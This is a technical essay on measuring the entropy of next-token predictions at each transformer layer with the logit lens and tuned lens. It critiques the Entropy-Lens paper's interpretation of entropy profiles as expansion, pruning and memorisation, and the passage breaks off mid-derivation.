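# Entropy of layer-by-layer next-token predictions in transformers

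## Reading a next-token distribution at every layer

A large language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. Nearly all such models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similarly built layers. Normally, the model converts only the state after the last layer into probabilities, but a researcher can apply the same conversion to the state after every layer to get a next-token distribution for each. The entropy of a distribution measures how widely its probability is spread. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) calls the sequence of these entropies from the first layer to the last an entropy profile.

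The profile is appealing because it takes little compute and has an intuitive interpretation. A rise in entropy from one layer to the next may mean that the model has brought in more candidate tokens, and a fall may mean that it has dropped some. This interpretation could be right, wrong, or right only for certain models and layers, and judging it requires knowing exactly how the entropy is computed.

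### From a prompt to a prediction

The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient running example. It has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It first uses a table to replace each token of the prompt with an embedding, a vector of 1,600 numbers, and then adds information about the token's position. From then on it keeps one vector of that length at every position in the text. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream.

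Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: for each position it computes a weighted mixture of material from that position and the earlier ones, and adds the result to the vector there. The feed-forward block (often "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a small neural network and again adds the result. Neither block overwrites anything. If h_ℓ stands for the residual stream at some position after layer ℓ, then

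h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output at layer ℓ) + (feed-forward output at layer ℓ).

After the last layer, the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of 48 attention blocks and 48 feed-forward blocks.

To predict the next token, the model takes the final vector at the last position of the prompt and first rescales it. This is the final normalisation. One common form, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; another, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a factor learned in training, and LayerNorm usually adds a learned offset as well. Next the model multiplies the rescaled vector by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which yields 50,257 scores called logits. GPT-2 reuses its embedding table for this purpose; many other models learn a separate matrix. Last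 comes softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

where z_v is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter here. A token whose logit is higher than another's by 1 gets about 2.72 times its probability, whatever the absolute scores are.

### The logit lens

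In August 2020 a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, described what happens if one takes an intermediate vector and treats it as though it were the final one. The post called the method the logit lens. In symbols, the distribution at layer ℓ is

p_ℓ = softmax(unembedding × norm(h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's own final normalisation. In practice a researcher runs the model once on a prompt and stores the residual stream after every layer. For layer 12, say, the researcher takes the stored vector at the chosen position, applies the final normalisation, multiplies by the unembedding and applies softmax, then does the same for layer 13 and so on up the stack. There is nothing to train. At the last layer the formula reproduces the model's actual output, so the final point of the sequence is exact.

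The full model never computes the distributions read from earlier layers. Reading layer 12 this way is equivalent to deleting the 36 layers above it and taking the truncated model's output. Layer 13 takes the vector h_12 as input, and h_12 may well hold information that later layers need but that makes no sense as a next-token prediction. The post includes the caveat that the lens extracts some of the information in the activations, and that other information there may be hard to express as scores over tokens.

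Even so, the results looked sensible. nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract and printed the most probable token at every second layer. After "GPT-3, an aut", some intermediate layers ranked "oreceptor" first, and later ones switched to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", earlier layers ranked "million" first and later ones a comma, though the true continuation was "billion". The top tokens were usually nonsense in the first few layers (though this phase was sometimes absent), then roughly the right part of speech or register, and then close to the final prediction, often well before the last layer. There were exceptions, such as when a sentence about the word "plasma" began to repeat itself and "plasma" ranked first only in the last layers, although the text had just shown the pattern.

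The post tracked these changes using the top token at each layer, the rank of the model's eventual top token at each layer, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It did not plot entropy. It said that the network's uncertainty had usually shrunk a great deal by the middle layers, but it based this on the rank plot, and the eventual top token can rank high in a flat distribution as well as in a peaked one.

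The lens would not work on every network. A network could perform exactly GPT-2's computation but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer, undoing the rotation when needed. It would lose no information and produce the same output, but the unembedding would produce gibberish everywhere except at the end. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why real transformers tend not to behave like this. First, each block adds to the vector, which makes it easy to leave the vector unchanged, so the meaning of each direction tends to persist from layer to layer. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. nostalgebraist conceded that these reasons did not explain why the first layer alone transformed the input so abruptly.

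The logit lens assumes that the intermediate vector already uses roughly the same coordinates as the last layer. Where this assumption fails, the formula still returns a valid distribution, and the failure can't be detected from its entropy alone. The issue came up early, when a May 2021 edit to the logit-lens post mentioned a variant decoder that greatly improved the results on some models. Researchers later developed the tuned lens, which fits a trained correction at each layer.

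Differences in normalisation, a smaller issue, can also make published values hard to reproduce. The plots in the original post use vectors after LayerNorm's rescaling but before its learned factors. In their equations, Ali and colleagues apply the unembedding directly to the intermediate vector, but the short program in their appendix applies the full final normalisation first. The program is the better guide because softmax is sensitive to scale. Doubling every logit keeps the tokens in the same order but gives the top token a larger share of the probability, which lowers the entropy. The length of the residual-stream vector varies with depth, so without normalisation, changes in length alone could raise or lower the entropy profile.

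### Entropy, effective tokens and the profile

A distribution over 50,257 tokens is too large to inspect by eye at every layer, so a summary is necessary, and the usual ones do not suit. Token number 9,000 is not "more" than token number 40 in any useful sense, which makes a mean or a variance over token numbers meaningless. Ali and colleagues chose Shannon entropy for this reason, since it depends on the probabilities alone and ignores the order in which the vocabulary happens to list its tokens. The definition is

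H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) ln p(v),

where a token with probability zero contributes nothing. With the natural logarithm, as here, the unit is the nat; with base-2 logarithms it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when a single token holds all the probability. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely. For GPT-2 that maximum is ln 50,257, or about 10.82 nats.

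Entropy in nats is easier to interpret when converted to an effective number of tokens, exp(H), which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. Ecologists use the same conversion to express the diversity of a habitat as a number of equally common species.

Suppose a toy model has three layers and a vocabulary of only four tokens, and that the logit lens gives the distributions below.

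| Layer | Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.386 | 4 | – |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.940 | 2.56 | −0.446 |
| 3 | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.168 | 1.18 | −0.773 |

The entropy in the second row is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × (0.1 × 2.303) = 0.940, so the effective number of tokens is exp(0.940) = 2.56. This number weights each token by its probability, so it can be fractional and can be less than four even though all four tokens still have some probability at layers 2 and 3.

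The entropy profile of this toy model is the list (1.386, 0.940, 0.168). The last column holds the entropy change, ΔH, which is a layer's entropy minus the previous layer's. The exponential of ΔH is the factor by which the effective number of tokens changes. From layer 1 to layer 2 this factor is exp(−0.446), or 0.64, which takes the effective number from 4 to 2.56. A given fall in nats therefore always removes the same proportion of the effective tokens. For example, a drop of 0.7 nats halves the effective number whether it starts at 20,000 or at 2.

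Each profile describes one position in one text. Ali and colleagues have a model generate text and compute one profile per generated token. To feed the profiles to a classifier, they arrange them in a grid of layers by tokens. To compare models, they average the profiles over the tokens, 32 of them in the 2026 version of the paper. They also plot depth as a fraction of the total number of layers, so that a model with 26 layers and one with 42 share an axis. Averaging can hide differences between tokens, because a flat average may come from profiles that are all flat or from a mixture in which some rise while others fall.

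### Other quantities with similar names

Several other measurements in the literature go by "entropy", and some of them also come as one number per layer.

Attention entropy is the entropy of the weights an attention block uses to combine information from different positions. These weights sum to one, so they form a distribution, and its entropy measures how widely the block draws on the preceding text. It is calculated over positions, not over the vocabulary. Earlier work linked a collapse of attention entropy to unstable training, which is a separate topic.

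The entropy of hidden representations, or matrix entropy, is computed from a whole collection of residual-stream vectors. Roughly, it is the entropy of the proportions of their variation that lie along each independent direction. A low value means that most of the variation lies along a few directions, and researchers have used this as a measure of compression. A layer can have low matrix entropy while the logit lens gives a wide distribution over tokens at the same layer, since the two calculations have different inputs.

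Surprisal is the easiest quantity to confuse with entropy because their formulas are similar. It is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. In the third row of the table, the entropy is 0.168 nats, while the surprisal is 0.030 if the first token follows and 4.605 if one of the others does. Entropy is the average surprisal if the next token is drawn from the model's own distribution, so it can be computed without knowing what comes next. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the wrong token, entropy is low and surprisal is high. In an appendix on memorisation, Ali and colleagues start with the surprisal of a text as an estimate of how much information the model lacks about it, then average this over the model's own predictions to get the entropy at each layer. They are right to present this link as heuristic, because the average under a model's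 predictions matches the average on real text only if the predictions match the text, and there is little reason to expect that of an early layer.

Entropy can also be tracked along the text, whereas an entropy profile stays at one position and tracks it across layers. *Where CoT Reasoning Commits*, by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, computes the entropy of the scores that individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) give to a question's answer options, and follows that entropy across the steps of a written chain of reasoning.

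### How the entropy profile got its current interpretation

The paper that named the entropy profile has changed its emphasis since it first appeared. Riccardo Ali, Francesco Caso, Christopher Irwin and Pietro Liò posted the first version on 23 February 2025 and a revision on 5 August 2025, both subtitled *The Information Signature of Transformer Computations*. A third version, dated 3 February 2026, is subtitled *Uncovering Decision Strategies in LLMs*.

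*Entropy-Lens* also appears under its new title on the website of ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The entry consists of a title and an abstract and does not show whether the work is a main-conference paper or a workshop contribution. The February text is still labeled "Preprint". This is not enough evidence to cite the work as a main-conference paper.

The two subtitles go with different claims. The main results in the 2025 versions concerned what could be recognised from entropy profiles, which differed between model families and kinds of prompt and carried some information about whether an answer was correct. The first version also included a conjecture that high-entropy layers might let a model explore more possible continuations before it "cooled down" to a few, much as a high temperature keeps an optimisation procedure from settling too soon. By 2026 a related idea had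 become central. The abstract now treats ΔH as a proxy for two strategies, expansion (more candidates) and pruning (fewer), and reports how skipping the layers with the largest rises or falls affects a model's accuracy.

The claim that an entropy profile reveals a model's strategy is much stronger than the claim that it distinguishes one model from another. A classifier can tell two models apart by their profiles whatever causes the difference, even if the cause has nothing to do with choosing a token. For the profile to reveal a strategy, a rise in entropy must come with an actual increase in candidate tokens, and that increase must be why the layers where it happens affect the answer.

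## What follows from the mathematics of entropy

The definition of entropy limits what an entropy profile can show for any model. Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the vocabulary, which makes it usable on tokens but also means it can't show which tokens are favoured. Suppose one layer gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the next gives "Rome" 0.9, and both spread the rest evenly over the other tokens. The prediction has changed completely, but ΔH is zero. A flat stretch of the profile can therefore mean either that nothing changed or that the leading tokens were fully replaced, and a researcher has to look at the tokens to tell which.

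### Equal entropy, different shapes

Entropy also leaves open how many tokens share most of the probability. Ali and colleagues call a token a candidate if it belongs to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.6. Consider a distribution with half its probability on one token and the other half spread evenly over 10,000 others. Its entropy is

0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln 20,000 = 5.30 nats.

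A distribution that gives one token a probability of 0.5 and 10,000 others 0.00005 each has an entropy of ln 200, or about 5.30 nats. A uniform distribution over 200 tokens has exactly the same entropy, so both have an effective number of 200. But reaching a total probability of 0.6 takes 120 tokens in the uniform distribution and at least 2,001 in the uneven one, where the leading token supplies 0.5 and 2,000 of the others supply the remaining 0.1.

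Entropy and the size of the candidate set can even move in opposite directions. For example, one layer of GPT-2 might give a uniform distribution over 100 tokens, which has an entropy of 4.61 nats and 60 candidates. The next layer might put a probability of 0.6 on a single token and spread the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other 50,256. Entropy would then rise to 5.00 nats, which would count as expansion, while the candidate set would shrink from 60 tokens to one. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a distribution with a one-token candidate set can have any entropy from zero to 5.00 nats.

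So a rise in entropy does not necessarily mean more candidates. Real layers may seldom produce distributions as lopsided as these, in which case the two quantities will mostly rise and fall together, but that has to be measured in trained models.

### Rényi entropy

The long tail of improbable tokens is responsible for these mismatches. In the uneven distribution above, the 10,000 minor tokens contribute 4.95 of the 5.30 nats. Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon's, has a parameter α that controls how much the tail counts:

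H_α(p) = ln(Σ_v p(v)^α) / (1 − α), for α > 0 and α ≠ 1.

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 shrinks the small ones relative to the large ones, and a power below 1 does the reverse. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy. As α approaches 0, it approaches the logarithm of the number of tokens with nonzero probability, and as α grows without limit, it approaches −ln of the largest probability. Exponentiating H_α gives an effective number of tokens for each α. The two distributions with equal Shannon entropy have very different effective numbers of tokens at some other values of α.

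| α | Half on one token, half over 10,000 | Uniform over 200 |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 10,001 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 5,100 | 200 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 200 |
| approaching infinity | 2 | 200 |

If one layer gave the uniform distribution and the next gave the uneven one, a researcher would report a 25-fold expansion using α = 0.5, a 50-fold pruning using α = 2, and no change using Shannon entropy.

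Ali and colleagues checked whether their results depend on α. They had models write poems, scientific pieces and chat logs, computed profiles for a range of α values, and measured how similar the profiles were. Below about α = 0.2 the profiles were almost identical. This is unavoidable because softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every layer's entropy approaches the logarithm of the vocabulary size as α approaches 0. Above about 20, the few most probable tokens dominated and the profiles again varied little. Between roughly 0.5 and 20, the profiles differed enough to be informative.

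They also trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a profile according to the labelled profiles closest to it, to recognise the three formats. They scored it by AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. With α at 0.5, 1 and 5, the scores were 97.3, 98.7 and 98.4 for Gemma-2-2B and 97.8, 97.8 and 96.6 for Llama-3.2-1B. Telling the formats apart evidently doesn't depend on using Shannon entropy (α = 1). But these scores only weakly support the interpretation in terms of candidates, because a classifier can use any consistent difference. It could score equally well at two values of α even if the same layer appeared to expand the set of candidates at one value and prune it at the other. Counting how often ΔH changes sign at the same layer and token as α goes from 0.5 to 5 would be a more relevant check, but neither of these analyses does so.

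### Lower entropy with the same ranking

Entropy can also fall when a layer only scales up the logits it received. A null model, a deliberately simple model with no selection among tokens, helps show how large this effect can be and gives a baseline for real measurements.

Write Z for the total Σ_u exp(z_u) in the softmax formula. Since −ln p(v) = ln Z − z_v, the entropy is

H = ln Z − Σ_v p(v) z_v,

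the logarithm of the total minus the probability-weighted average logit. Now let the logits of all V tokens be independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(z) under that distribution is exp(σ²/2), so ln Z is close to ln V + σ²/2. Weighting a Gaussian by exp(z) moves its centre from 0 to σ² without changing its width, so the weighted average logit is close to σ². Subtracting one from the other gives

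H ≈ ln V − σ²/2.

The result comes from a physics paper, *The Random Energy Model* (Derrida, 1980), which solved a toy model of a disordered material with 2^N states whose energies are independent Gaussian draws. Its entropy formula becomes the one above if each state is a token and each logit is minus the energy divided by the temperature. The formula holds while σ² is below 2 ln V. When σ² reaches 2 ln V, the formula gives zero entropy, and the material in Derrida's model freezes into its lowest-energy states. In a language model, a handful of tokens would hold nearly all the probability. For GPT-2's vocabulary, this happens at a σ of about 4.65.

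Fort and Ganguli (2019) applied Derrida's model to neural networks in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*. They studied the loss landscape (how a network's error varies with its weights), drawing in part on the common observation that a classifier's predictions become more concentrated during training. They reproduced this effect with independent Gaussian logits just by increasing σ, and found that the variance of the logits in a small image classifier grew during training. They looked at changes over training time rather than depth, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

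With V = 50,257, multiplying all the logits by 1.5, so that σ goes from 2 to 3, lowers the entropy from about 8.82 to 6.32 nats. The effective number of tokens drops from about 6,800 to about 560, and no token changes rank. (The formula describes the limit of a very large vocabulary. At σ = 3 a real draw of 50,257 logits would tend to have somewhat more entropy, because the formula includes a contribution from extreme logits that a vocabulary of this size usually lacks.)

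The candidate set also shrinks. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) gives the share of softmax probability that lies above any threshold when the scores are Gaussian. Applied here, its formula puts the candidate set at about 2,030 tokens for σ = 2 and about 150 for σ = 3, with all 150 among the original 2,030. A researcher would see entropy fall and the candidates narrow to a subset of the previous layer's, as if the model were pruning, even though the only change was that every score was multiplied by 1.5.

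"Pruning" is a fair description of what happens to the distribution, since the lower-ranked tokens lose probability, and this matters when a sampling rule picks tokens at random. But the tokens that drop out were already ranked lowest, and a rule that always takes the top token would give the same output before and after. The phrase "decision strategy" suggests that a layer has separated good candidates from bad ones, and a fall in entropy is not enough to establish that.

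The conclusion does not depend on the Gaussian assumption. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves that raising the temperature of a softmax (dividing all its logits by a larger number) increases its entropy at a rate proportional to the probability-weighted variance of the logits. Scaling up the logits therefore lowers entropy unless they are all equal. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) shows that when logits have a small spread, whatever their distribution, entropy is approximately the logarithm of their number minus half their variance, which matches the Gaussian formula. Both papers study attention weights, but the same algebra applies to a softmax over tokens.

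The final normalisation gives every vector the same overall length before the unembedding, but this prevents a layer from stretching the differences between logits only if the whole vector affects the prediction. Suppose a residual-stream vector is the sum of a part that gives tokens different logits and a part that raises every token's logit equally. Softmax cancels the uniform part. If a layer removes some of that part, normalisation enlarges what remains to restore the length, so all the differences between logits grow by the same factor and the entropy falls without any change in the ranking of tokens.

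Real logits are not independent. The logits of tokens with related meanings tend to rise and fall together, and a few logits may be far higher than the rest, so ln V − σ²/2 is not a reliable estimate of an actual layer's entropy. A better baseline would rescale the actual logits at layer 12 to match the standard deviation at layer 13, then compute the entropy. If the result accounts for most of the measured ΔH and the token ranking has barely changed, little of the entropy change remains for selective pruning to explain. A large change in the ranking would mean that the null model is wrong about that layer.

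### Falling entropy and information

A trained model's weights are fixed, so the states at all positions after layer 12, together with the weights of the upper layers, determine the final distribution exactly. The upper layers therefore add no information about the next token in Shannon's sense, even if the entropy of the predictions falls from layer to layer.

The data processing inequality states that applying a function to data cannot increase the data's mutual information with anything else. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another. The states after layer 13 of a transformer are a function of the states after layer 12, so they cannot contain more information about the next word of a text. This applies to the states at all positions taken together. The vector at a single position can gain information, because attention brings in information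 from earlier positions, but that information was already in the states at those positions.

What changes with depth is how easily a readout can get at the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this idea a formal definition. They begin with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is worthless to a reader who can't. So they first fix a family of predictors, 𝒱, that the reader can use, and then define the remaining uncertainty about Y given X as

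H_𝒱(Y|X) = the lowest average of −ln f[x](y) over all predictors f in 𝒱,

where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the actual outcome y after seeing x. Usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers this figure. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, the definition gives back Shannon's conditional entropy and mutual information. A smaller family can only leave the uncertainty the same or raise it. And usable information, unlike mutual information, can increase with processing, as it does when someone decrypts the message. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that there is no conflict with the data processing inequality here, since the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

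Usable information, as defined by Xu and colleagues, is a better framework for entropy profiles. It allows for a layer that makes the next token decodable by the unembedding without adding information to what the states below already contained. But an entropy profile does not measure usable information. The definition uses the best predictor in a family, whereas the logit lens applies a single predictor that has not been fitted to the layer. More importantly, the definition scores each prediction against the actual outcome, which entropy does not take into account.

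Suppose that in the four-token toy model from earlier, the first token actually follows half of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. The uniform distribution at layer 1 has an average surprisal of 1.386 nats, equal to its entropy. The distribution at layer 3, (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), has an entropy of 0.168 nats, but its average surprisal is 0.5 × 0.030 + 0.5 × 4.605 = 2.318 nats. From layer 1 to layer 3, entropy falls by 1.22 nats but average surprisal rises by 0.93 nats, so by this measure the predictions get worse.

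Average entropy and average surprisal are equal if the readout is calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a probability of 0.3 follow about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration has to hold at each layer separately, and good calibration at the output does not guarantee good calibration at lower layers, where readouts differ considerably.

### The memorisation argument

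Ali and colleagues use their heuristic link between surprisal and entropy to support the more ambitious claim that the entropy profile shows how a model's memorisation of its training data is distributed across its layers. Readers of entropy profiles could easily adopt several of the argument's premises without noticing.

The argument starts from a definition that they attribute to Brown and colleagues (2021), who equate memorisation with the mutual information between the training data X and the trained model Θ̂:

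mem(X, Θ̂) = H(X) − H(X|Θ̂).

Here the model counts as a random quantity, since different training sets would have produced different weights. Ali and colleagues then turn to Morris and colleagues (2025), who want to know the length of the shortest description of an individual text x given the model. Nobody can compute that exactly, so Morris and colleagues approximate it by −ln p(x|θ̂), the surprisal of the text under the particular trained model θ̂. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, would produce a code of this length using the model's predictions.

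From there Ali and colleagues average the surprisal over the model's own predictions, which turns it into an entropy. They assume that the distribution of possible trained models is concentrated around the actual one, so that this entropy approximates H(X|Θ̂). Finally they repeat the calculation for Θ̂_i, the model cut off after layer i. The entropy profile becomes the sequence

H(X|Θ̂_i) = H(X) − I(X; Θ̂_i),

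where I stands for mutual information. H(X) is the same at every layer, so a lower entropy at layer i would mean that the first i layers have memorised more.

The compression step is sound. Any set of predictions, including a truncated model's, gives a valid code, so the average surprisal of the training data is an upper limit on H(X|Θ̂), though it may be a very loose one. If training involved no randomness and different datasets always led to different weights, the weights would identify the dataset and H(X|Θ̂) would be zero, even though the model's next-token predictions would still have plenty of entropy. The argument's mistake is to equate uncertainty about which data a model was trained on with the spread of the model's predictions.

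Averaging over the model's own predictions then removes even the upper limit. An overconfident layer can have an entropy far below the surprisal of the real text, as in the toy example, and would appear to have memorised text it predicts badly. The step requires the readout at every layer to be well calibrated for the training data in particular. Most of the profiles in *Entropy-Lens* come from text the models generated.

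Even if all of this worked, the final equation would not distinguish between two parts of memorisation. According to Ali and colleagues, Brown and colleagues separate a part that reflects generalisation, or knowledge of the process that produced the data, from an unintended part that is specific to the dataset. A model may have the same low entropy when it continues "Monday, Tuesday", because it has learned the days of the week, and when it continues the first half of a private phone number, probably because it has memorised the number.

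The assumption about concentration would also make memorisation, as the argument first defined it, close to zero. If training led to almost the same model whatever the dataset, that model would carry almost no information about which dataset it came from. The argument needs only the weaker assumption that other training runs would have given similar entropies, even if their weights were quite different. That is plausible for runs of the same design, but it doesn't support the argument's other steps.

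The most serious difficulty comes from cutting the model off at successive layers. The truncated models are nested, since deleting layer 13 from the model that ends there gives the model that ends at layer 12. Θ̂_12 is thus a function of Θ̂_13, and by the data processing inequality it cannot have more mutual information with the training data than Θ̂_13 does. This means H(X|Θ̂_i) cannot rise from one layer to the next, so if the entropy profile reliably rises anywhere in the stack, it is not measuring H(X|Θ̂_i). Ali and colleagues report that their profiles do not follow a simple monotonic trend, though they take this as a sign of non-trivial patterns of information storage.

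This objection doesn't apply to usable information, because a fixed readout can extract less from layer 13 than from layer 12. A study of memorisation based on usable information would compare the surprisal of the actual next token at every layer, for passages from the training data and for similar passages the model had never seen. If surprisal became lower for the training passages at some layer, memorised text would first be available to the readout there. The entropy profile can't be used for this, because its formula doesn't include the actual next token.

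## How the choice of readout alters the entropy profile

The same residual-stream vector can have high entropy under one readout and low entropy under another. A change in entropy between layers can therefore mean that the vector changed in a way that matters for the next token, or only that the readout fits it better or worse. To tell these apart, it helps to know where the logit lens is inaccurate, what a trained correction changes, and which details of the calculation can shift the entropy by several nats.

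### Why the unembedding misreads earlier layers

A model learns its unembedding for vectors that have passed through every layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the final logits in terms of an intermediate state:

final logits = unembedding × norm(h_ℓ + everything the later layers add).

The logit lens treats the later layers' additions to the state as zero. Training does not make these additions average to zero over many texts, so omitting them can bias the predictions. Suppose that layers 13 to 48 of GPT-2 together add roughly the same vector whatever the prompt. The unembedding will have adapted to states that contain this vector, but the state after layer 12 lacks it, so the lens will favour some tokens over others for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

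The coordinates also drift with depth. Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance of the residual-stream vectors (how much each entry varies, and which entries vary together) at every layer of Pythia 12B, an open model built for interpretability research. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their covariances, and the last layer often differed sharply from those before it. Two outlier dimensions appeared at layer 4, with so much variance that they dominated the comparison. A readout sensitive to such dimensions can give very different results before and after the layer where they appear.

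The logit lens fails on some models. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried to make it work on the GPT-Neo family by adding a variant decoder that runs the model's last transformer layer on the intermediate vector before the unembedding, but this worked only partly. On an example text, GPT-Neo-2.7B gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the lens's top token was often the token the model had just read, which is seldom a plausible continuation.

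### The tuned lens

Their remedy was to correct each layer's vector before decoding it:

p_ℓ = softmax(unembedding × norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

The vector b_ℓ represents the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A_ℓ converts layer ℓ's coordinates to those of the last layer. Together they form an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant), and the model's weights stay frozen.

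Training starts with maps that change nothing, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training then adjusts each map to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution. The target is the model's prediction rather than the word that came next, so training doesn't reward a map for learning facts about language that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps took under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. For the largest GPT-2, A_ℓ would have 2.56 million entries, while each layer's new unembedding would have 80 million. They found that training new unembeddings took longer and often gave worse predictions.

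"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compares the logit lens and the tuned lens on bias and perplexity. To measure bias, each token's probability is averaged over many positions, once under the lens and once under the final layer, and the bias is the KL divergence between the two averages. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits (2.8 to 3.5 nats) at most layers, even with the last transformer layer kept in the readout. By comparison, the bias of Pythia 160M relative to Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size, was 0.0068 bits. The divergence between the averages can't exceed the average divergence at individual positions, so at those layers the logit lens's average divergence from the model's output was at least around 4 to 5 bits per token.

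Belrose and colleagues argue that a bias this large means the sequence of logit-lens predictions can't be read as a belief that responds to evidence. A rational forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable in advance, but anyone who knew which tokens the logit lens gives too little probability could bet against its predictions and win. The tuned lens had much lower bias.

The tuned lens also had lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal of the actual next token. This held for every Pythia model and for GPT-NeoX-20B, and the results varied less between separately trained models. On BLOOM 560M, it did better whether or not the readout kept the last transformer layer.

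Trained lenses also make it harder to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, since two lenses trained separately might differ for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general web text, the divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna, and on a set of assistant conversations they found no significant difference. One lens could therefore serve both models, although a small increase in average divergence doesn't guarantee that it gives the same entropy at each layer as a lens trained on Vicuna.

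### Does the tuned lens use what the model uses?

A trained readout can pick up on patterns that correlate with the output but play no part in producing it. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most. They removed a direction by replacing the vector's component along it with that component's average over the dataset. They then removed the same directions from the model's own state and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and little on the model, but even the directions with the least influence on the lens had some effect on the model.

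They also tested whether the same change to a hidden state shifts the lens's distribution and the final distribution in similar ways. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer, swapped in the values from a different text, and compared the two shifts. The shifts were more alike at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

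These are good reasons to prefer the tuned lens for identifying which tokens a hidden state makes likely, but they are weaker evidence that its entropy is accurate. An intervention can make "dog" more likely in both distributions while the lens's entropy remains far too low or far too high.

Two readouts can both be unbiased and still have different entropies. In a language with two equally common words, one readout might give each word a probability of 0.5 at every position, while another gives a probability of 1 to the first word at half the positions and to the second word at the rest. Both give each word an average probability of 0.5, so both could be unbiased, but the first has an entropy of 0.693 nats and the second has 0.

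### Would a rise in entropy survive a change of lens?

Changing the lens can reverse a conclusion about depth. For each multiple-choice question, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing, and compared it with the point in training after which the model's answer stopped changing. They expected questions learned late to need more layers. The correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks with the tuned lens, but negative on two with the logit lens. On one of those two, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. These results concern top answers rather than entropy, but they show that a finding made with one readout may not hold with another.

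In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) computed entropy at every layer with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. They trained a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) on these entropies and other features, such as the rank of the model's chosen token, to predict whether the model's answer to a trivia question was correct. The classifier was almost equally accurate with either lens on the three Llama models for which they tried both: 78.2% with the logit lens and 77.9% with the tuned lens on LLaMA 3 8B, 77.9% and 77.5% on LLaMA 2 13B, and 77.6% and 77.5% on LLaMA 2 7B.

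The two entropy profiles can have different shapes even if the forest does equally well with either. Decision trees split the data at thresholds, so they depend almost entirely on how examples rank on each feature. If questions rank similarly by logit-lens and tuned-lens entropy at each layer, average entropy can rise from layer 12 to layer 13 under one lens and fall under the other without changing the forest's performance. The other features could also make up for differences in entropy.

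The tuned lens's training objective gives a more direct reason to expect many average rises to disappear. Write p for the final distribution, q for the lens's distribution at some layer, and z_v for the lens's logits. Suppose that training can scale all the logits at that layer up or down by a common factor. At the best factor, a small further change makes no difference to the average KL divergence, which requires that

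average of Σ_v q(v) z_v = average of Σ_v p(v) z_v.

Because −ln q(v) equals ln Z − z_v, where Z is again the softmax total, this gives

average H(q) = average H(p) + average KL(p‖q).

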